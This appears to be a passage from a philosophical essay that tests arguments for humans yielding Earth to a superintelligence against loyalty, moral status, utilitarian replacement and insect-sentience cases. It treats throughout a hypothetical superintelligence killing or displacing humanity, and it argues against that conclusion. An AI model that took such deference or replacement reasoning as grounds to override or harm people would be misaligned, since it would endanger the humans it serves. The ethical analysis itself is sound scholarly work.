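McMahan, one of Williams's doctoral students, makes the most useful objection to him in the memoir *Bernard Williams*. McMahan accepts that he has a much stronger reason to help his own child than to help a stranger, but argues that the stranger's not being his child doesn't weaken his reason not to *kill* the stranger. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle when other children need one more, but he may not steal another child's bicycle for her. McMahan adds that belonging to the same species is a weak tie, much more like belonging to the same race than like being someone's parent.

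McMahan was writing about how people treat animals, but his distinction helps humans in the reference case. People deciding whether to give up Earth are deciding whether to provide a benefit, and they may give some extra weight to their own kind. The machine is deciding whether to kill them. It might be as loyal to other machines as humans are to each other, but on McMahan's view, that loyalty doesn't weaken its reasons against killing outsiders.

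McMahan's rule protects people better than Williams's question does. If the only question were which side everyone was on, the superintelligence could answer that it was on its own side. Humans would be free to resist, like Stirner facing the tiger, but would have no grounds for complaint when they lost. McMahan's rule also limits what humans may do. Loyalty alone wouldn't entitle them to kill a conscious superintelligence, so they would need to appeal to self-defence. Loyalty certainly wouldn't entitle them to destroy peaceful digital minds to get more energy for themselves.

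Some humans might side with the machine, as Williams expects utilitarians to do in his example. Family ties can bind people who don't feel them, since a mother who dislikes her son still has to feed him. But loyalty to a larger group is easier to override. Most of us admire Germans who worked against their own government during the Second World War. On Williams's theory of reasons, someone who wouldn't come to care about humanity however clearly she thought has no reason to be loyal to it. Humans resisting the machine could call her a traitor, but they couldn't show her that she had made a mistake.

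A person may sacrifice her own life for a superintelligence, but not her neighbours' lives. Helping it kill them would be just as wrong if she were an alien, so the wrong doesn't depend on her being human.

### Whether an AI could become one of us

If shared history justifies partiality towards humans, other beings might one day qualify for it too. Shulman and Bostrom observe that many of our moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. One such assumption is that anyone who has taken a full part in human culture must be human. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* suggests that as the market for AI companions grows, many people might come to believe they have close relationships with digital minds. If people and conscious machines had done science and raised children together for a few centuries, it would be strange to call the machines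 outsiders. Grau's everyday idea of a human being, which already allows for silicon people, might expand to include them.

Pugh and his colleagues could object that these machines would have missed the most important part of human history, because they would arrive after humans had developed their distinctive capacities. Dogs have lived with us for thousands of years, but they had no part in developing language, science or law either. Newborn babies also arrive after that development, but they inherit membership from their parents. A machine that learned to think from human books and conversation might claim to have inherited it too.

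Copying makes it harder to judge what loyalty people owe an AI. If a family's AI companion of thirty years made a thousand copies of itself, each copy would remember the children growing up, though only the original had been there. Hurka's example of the cloned wife suggests that the family owes the copies no special loyalty. But the clone has no memories of the marriage, while the copies would remember the family, and it would seem cruel to treat them as strangers. A companion that felt nothing would be easier to judge. People might treasure it as a musician treasures an old violin, but it could not be loyal to them in return.

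A superintelligence that arrived tomorrow and asked for Earth would have no shared history with us. One that had belonged to human society for centuries might have as good a claim to our partiality as a stranger in another country, and in that case people could no longer favour each other over it just for being human. But it would have the same reason to favour them, and belonging to a group doesn't entitle a member to everything the others need to live. Siblings often share a longer and closer history than fellow citizens do, and hardly anyone thinks one must die so that another can have a better life.

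## The objection that these arguments prove too much

Anselm, an eleventh-century monk, argued that God must exist because God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, and existing is greater than not existing. Another monk, Gaunilo, replied that similar reasoning would establish the existence of a perfect island. There is no such island, so something must be wrong with Anselm's argument. But *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* points out that the island example doesn't explain where the argument goes wrong.

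An argument proves too much if it would also establish something we have strong reason to reject. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi distinguishes three things a critic might mean by this: that at least one premise must be false if the reasoning is valid, that the reasoning must be invalid if the premises are all true, or that the premises may give the conclusion some support without settling it. The argument "The superintelligence is cleverer than we are, so it is entitled to Earth" is invalid. It becomes valid if we add the premise that cleverer beings are entitled to whatever less clever beings live on, but a critic can then ask who else would have a right to take others' land under that premise.

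Advocates of deference have already accepted humanity's death as a conclusion, however bad that may seem, so a critic needs to find other consequences that they would want to avoid.

### More capable humans

If greater intelligence entitled a being to take what others need to live, a brilliant physicist could evict her neighbours. If we had to obey anyone with better judgement, even at the cost of our lives, the wisest citizens could order the rest to die. Freitas's thermoethics gives greater rights to whatever creates more order, so a hard-working engineer would have greater rights than someone who slept all day. Hardly anyone who welcomes a superintelligent successor wants to treat people this way.

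Kagan calls a version of this difficulty "the problem of normal variation". If moral status rises with psychological capacities, ordinary adults must differ slightly in status, because they differ slightly in those capacities. He is not very worried, since these differences are trivial compared with the gap between a fly and a person, and we may be justified in ignoring them. That works for most decisions, but suppose two patients need the same liver and would benefit equally from it. The only relevant difference between them would be their slight difference in status, and the theory would imply that the cleverer patient should get the liver.

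Kagan also considers a view on which status stops rising across the normal human range and perhaps starts rising again above it. He finds it hard to see what would be so special about the range humans happen to occupy. He prefers a limited hierarchy, in which animals rank below people but all people are equal. *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* argues that he still fails to explain away the ranking of normal humans, a problem that threshold views avoid.

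Humans with severe cognitive impairments are a harder case. Kagan accepts that their status would be lower than other people's, though he raises it somewhat because they could have been persons. He admits that most of us will find this difficult to accept. An advocate of deference has a much worse problem, because they also need a higher status to give a claim to the lives of those below. On that view, the rest of us would have a claim to the lives of the most impaired.

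The welfare argument compares how much people would gain from resources, and doesn't rank the people themselves. Money usually does more good for the poor than for the rich, so a utilitarian will often take resources from the most successful, but he will also take them from people who benefit little from them. A man with severe depression might need years of expensive treatment to become slightly happier, while a cheerful neighbour might get more happiness from a holiday at the same price. If nothing else were at stake, the argument implies that the money should go on the holiday.

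### A mind above the superintelligence

Suppose humans give up Earth to a superintelligence, and a year later a still greater mind asks the superintelligence to give it up. If superiority was a good enough reason for humans to yield, the superintelligence should yield too.

This doesn't make the argument for deference contradict itself, though some people think it does. A contradiction would require two minds that each had to yield to the other, and they can't both be more intelligent. If there is a best possible being, perhaps because physics limits how much any mind can do, the demand to yield would end with that being. Even if every mind could be improved on, each would only have to yield when a better one appeared.

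The argument would leave nobody safe except the best possible being, and neither humans nor the machine in the reference case has any reason to think it is that being. An advocate could say in the argument's favour that it applies equally to humans and machines, but this problem would remain.

The prospect of further replacements also weakens the machine's case for taking Earth now. On Shulman and Bostrom's illustrative figures, digital minds might get 120 times as much life as humans from the same energy. If each new kind of mind were 10% more efficient than the last, reaching that figure would take about fifty replacements. A utilitarian who could foresee all fifty would rather go straight to the last one, so humans could reasonably object to dying for a first machine that will soon be obsolete. This objection would only work for a time, because eventually there would be a machine that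 nobody expected to be surpassed.

If deference is owed to a mind because its judgement is better, then deferring means obeying. The superintelligence would have to obey a greater mind, but would have to give up its existence only if that mind told it to.

### Killing everyone to replace them

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that utilitarians should aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, Smart (1958) imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Anyone left alive would suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so under Popper's principle the ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart thought we would all regard this as wicked.

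Popper also had a principle against tyranny, which the ruler might seem to violate. Smart answered that tyranny is wrong largely because it leads to misery in the long run, and that a "benevolent world-exploder" would leave nobody alive to suffer it.

Smart's ruler doesn't replace anyone, so the example differs from the reference case. A negative utilitarian wouldn't care whether a superior mind inherited Earth, because a lifeless planet would contain no more suffering than a planet of blissful machines. Smart thought ordinary utilitarianism did better, since it counts the happiness the weapon would destroy.

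Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that ordinary utilitarianism does no better. In his case "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill everyone and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that the killing is right if it would make total well-being even slightly greater. For example, if eight billion people each have forty years left, replacing them with adults who will live just as long and be 1% happier produces a gain worth 3.2 billion years of ordinary life.

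If humans should give way to beings with more total well-being, they should do so even when the difference is slight. The same reasoning would support killing everyone in a paradise without suffering to make room for beings with slightly more well-being in total, so even humanity's happy successors could be replaced in turn.

Utilitarians often reply to such examples that killing would almost never have the best results in real life. They may add that a good utilitarian would train herself never to consider it. Knutsson points out that, under utilitarianism, an act that produces the best outcome is still right even if a well-trained person wouldn't perform it. He also thinks a president or dictator might do more good by being prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances.

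Knutsson finds the killing harder to defend when its purpose is to create happiness. We accept some killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a passer-by, but creating happier people doesn't seem a serious enough reason. He isn't neutral, since he thinks positive well-being doesn't exist and says he has never detected any in his own experience, but one can accept his point about killing without sharing that view.

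Shiller's thesis escapes this objection because he rules out killing, though he recognises that some readers will treat even voluntary replacement as a reductio.

### Insects and simple machines

A superintelligence isn't the only thing that could outweigh humanity. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, start from two claims that many people would find reasonable. One is that how much concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. The other is that many insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so their combined weight would be

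10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³ humans.

That is 1,250 times the human population. Even if there were only a 10% chance that insects felt anything, their expected weight would be 125 times ours. A driver who had to steer a runaway trolley into either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants should hit your neighbour, because the ants would count for as much as ten people.

Simple AI systems could have the same effect. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a planet covered in server farms that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful minds. The expected number of blissful minds would be a trillion, again 125 times the human population.

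Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong press this point against recent books on sentience. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch says we should take proportionate precautions against causing suffering to any creature that might realistically be sentient, and he leaves citizens' panels to decide what is proportionate. No such panel would demolish London to save the animals that die there every year. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that if the panel gave each species seats according to its numbers and likely sentience, insects would have about a hundred seats for every seat held by a human.

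Jeff Sebo goes further in an article that predates his book *The Moral Circle*. He accepts what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion", that we should prefer a population of ants to one of humans if the ants would have more total pleasure and all else were equal. But he thinks humans should survive for now, partly because they might later settle the galaxy and create far more happy beings than Earth could hold. That reason would not apply in the reference case, because a superintelligence could settle the galaxy without us.

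Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether to accept the conclusion that humans should give way or to reject the principles that lead to it.

If the principles are right, the superintelligence may also have to give way to vast numbers of tiny minds, since together they might get more pleasure from Earth than it would.

### Which arguments have which problem

| Ground for deference | Would more capable humans displace others? | Would a greater mind displace the superintelligence? | Would it justify killing everyone to make room for happier beings? | Could insects or simple AI systems outweigh humanity? |
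|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Yes | Yes | Only if they also created more order | Yes, if what matters is the total |
| Intelligence | Yes | Yes | Only if they were also more intelligent | No |
| Welfare | Only if they got more welfare from the same resources | Only if it got more welfare from the same resources | Yes | Yes |
| Moral status | Yes on a graded view, no on a threshold view | Yes, if its status was higher | No, if their status was the same as ours | Only if many lesser claims add up to a greater one |
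| Judgement | Yes, by commanding them | Yes, by commanding it | Only if the best judge ordered it | No |

Replacement and insects are the hardest cases for arguments from total welfare. These arguments count welfare regardless of who is superior, so an ant's limited abilities don't exclude it. Someone who argues from individual superiority can ignore ants but has to explain why the same superiority wouldn't let some humans rule or displace others. A critic therefore has to choose an example that fits the argument. De Garis could reasonably say that ten million ants are irrelevant to his view, because nobody thinks they add up to a godlike intellect.

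An advocate might combine the two kinds of argument, for example by multiplying welfare by moral status as Kagan does, which would reduce the weight of each insect. If an insect had a thousandth of a human's status and a millionth of our capacity for pleasure and pain, all the insects together would count for ten billion humans, still slightly more than are alive today.

### Accepting the consequences or avoiding them

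Some advocates will accept these implications. Knutsson translates a passage by the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who imagines a night sky in which every light is "a blissful robot" and asks why we wouldn't step down for beings like that. Tännsjö may have had a gradual, peaceful change in mind. Knutsson knows of no text in which Tännsjö defends killing everyone for this purpose, though a consistent utilitarian could defend it.

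Logic alone can't refute someone who rejects a premise because of what it implies, a move *One Man's Modus Ponens* calls a "Moorean shift". Suppose a woman is 60% confident that all the premises of a valid argument are true, but only 5% confident in its conclusion. She has made a mistake, because the conclusion is true whenever the premises are and so must be at least as probable. She could correct it by becoming more confident in the conclusion or less confident in the premises.

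Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, gives an example of how people can come to accept a conclusion they first rejected. A man enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but a cow is standing in the only place where he can do it, and the swing would smash her skull. Someone who eats meat for the extra pleasure might look for a principle that permits eating meat but forbids the swing. If he can't find one, he might decide that the swing is acceptable after all.

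The choice depends on which belief is more secure. Most of us are far more certain that killing everyone for a 1% gain in happiness would be wrong than that we must always produce the greatest total happiness. An advocate can still keep the principle, but must then accept every consequence the table lists for it, and each one makes the principle less believable.

An advocate who wants to avoid ranking humans can say that a superintelligence would differ from us in kind. The cleverest person and the dullest can both hold a conversation and plan a holiday, whereas the machine might have abilities that we couldn't describe. This could explain why the physicist may not evict her neighbours. But the superintelligence might itself have to defer to a mind of some higher kind, and the reply doesn't address the cases of happier replacements or insects. The advocate also has to explain why the new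 ability gives its owner a claim to what others live on. A bird's ability to fly is different in kind from anything a mole can do, but it doesn't entitle birds to moles' burrows.

Utilitarians often reply that we shouldn't trust our reactions to these examples. Tännsjö argues that evolution made us reluctant to kill with our hands, and that whether a killing involves physical force is morally irrelevant. He may be right about a doctor who cuts up one patient to save five. But Smart's ruler kills painlessly from a distance, and what he does still seems wicked, so an aversion to physical force can't be the whole explanation.

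We may also be unable to grasp such large numbers or such intense happiness. Knutsson answers that we can describe smaller cases, with fewer people and ordinary levels of happiness, and the killing still seems wrong. Sebo thinks our moral faculties are outdated, and he could be right, since nothing in our history prepared us to compare ourselves with 10¹⁹ insects. But the belief that more happiness is always better comes from the same faculties, so if we distrust them, we also have less reason to hold that belief.

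The remaining option is to add a constraint against killing. This would forbid most of what seems wrong in the cases of the physicist, the ruler and the trolley driver. It would also forbid the superintelligence from taking Earth by force, so the advocate would have to give up the conclusion he added the constraint to save. He could still ask people to make way voluntarily.

He might try to keep the conclusion by limiting the constraint's protection to the highest beings. Humans would then have the status that animals have under what Nozick calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Nozick thinks that view leaves animals too subordinate, since people might always gain more from an animal's death than the animal lost. Humans would have the same complaint against the machine.

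### Human priority over animals

People already treat animals much as the machine proposes to treat us. They clear forests for farmland and kill the animals that live there, usually without wondering whether they are entitled to. If superior abilities give a machine no claim over humans, they can't by themselves give humans a claim over animals, so we need another reason to put ourselves first.

Loyalty to our own species is one candidate, but as McMahan argues, loyalty to your own side doesn't weaken your reasons against killing outsiders.

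The ability to act morally might be a better basis for protecting humans but not animals. *Gorgons Visit Earth*, a blog post by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, imagines aliens as far above us as we are above ants who want to experiment on humans. If the aliens have no morality, asking what they would think permissible is as pointless as asking it about a lion. If they do have one, they should recognise us as fellow moral agents who can understand and follow shared rules, and leave us alone. Animals can't follow such rules, so the same reasoning would not protect them.

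The philosopher Robert C. Jones objected in the comments on the post that moral agency comes in degrees. Children gradually acquire it, and bonobos may have some of it. The writer answered that something can come in degrees and still have a limit, just as temperature can't fall below absolute zero, and that someone who understands moral rules and fully controls his actions has reached the limit of moral agency. This reply is plausible enough to cast doubt on the idea of a super-agent, but it doesn't address Jones's other objection, that some humans are not moral agents. Babies, for example, would have no protection of their own if moral agency were the only basis for it.

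Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to put typical humans just above a line that gives them priority over every other animal, and then deny that a further line could give a machine priority over them. A convenient belief can still be true, but the more a theory favours the people who hold it, the more they should want a reason for drawing the line there that would not look like special pleading from the position of a cow or a machine. Our ability to ask whether a rule is fair is such a reason, though it supports equality among those who have that ability better than it supports doing as we like to everyone else.

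Kagan's hierarchy gives people priority over animals, but it also implies that a machine could have priority over people. He finds that possibility humbling but not unacceptable. He also denies that the hierarchy excuses the way we treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

His rivals, whom he calls unitarians, give everyone the same moral status. On their view, a person has priority over an animal, or a machine over a person, only when the first has more to lose. Unitarians don't have to be utilitarians, and a unitarian who accepts a constraint against harming the innocent will apply it to animals too.

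That combination gives humans the most consistent grounds for refusing the machine. They could say that nobody may kill a harmless creature just because someone else would get more out of its body or its land, but they would then have to stop killing animals for food they don't need. Nozick reached a similar conclusion about eating meat in the United States for a different reason, which was that he judged the extra benefits too small to justify it.

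Some people defend eating meat by saying that farm animals would never have lived if nobody wanted to eat them. Nozick compares this argument to the case of a couple who have an extra child in order to kill and eat it at the age of three, or twenty-three. The child would not otherwise have existed, but once it exists, it has claims even against the people who made it for that purpose. By the same reasoning, even a superintelligence that had bred humans would not be entitled to kill them.

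People could still take antibiotics and kill locusts that threaten a harvest, because their own lives depend on doing so. A machine that needed Earth for its own survival could appeal to the same exception. The exception does not cover a machine that merely has a better use for Earth, or a person who eats bacon because he slightly prefers it to beans.
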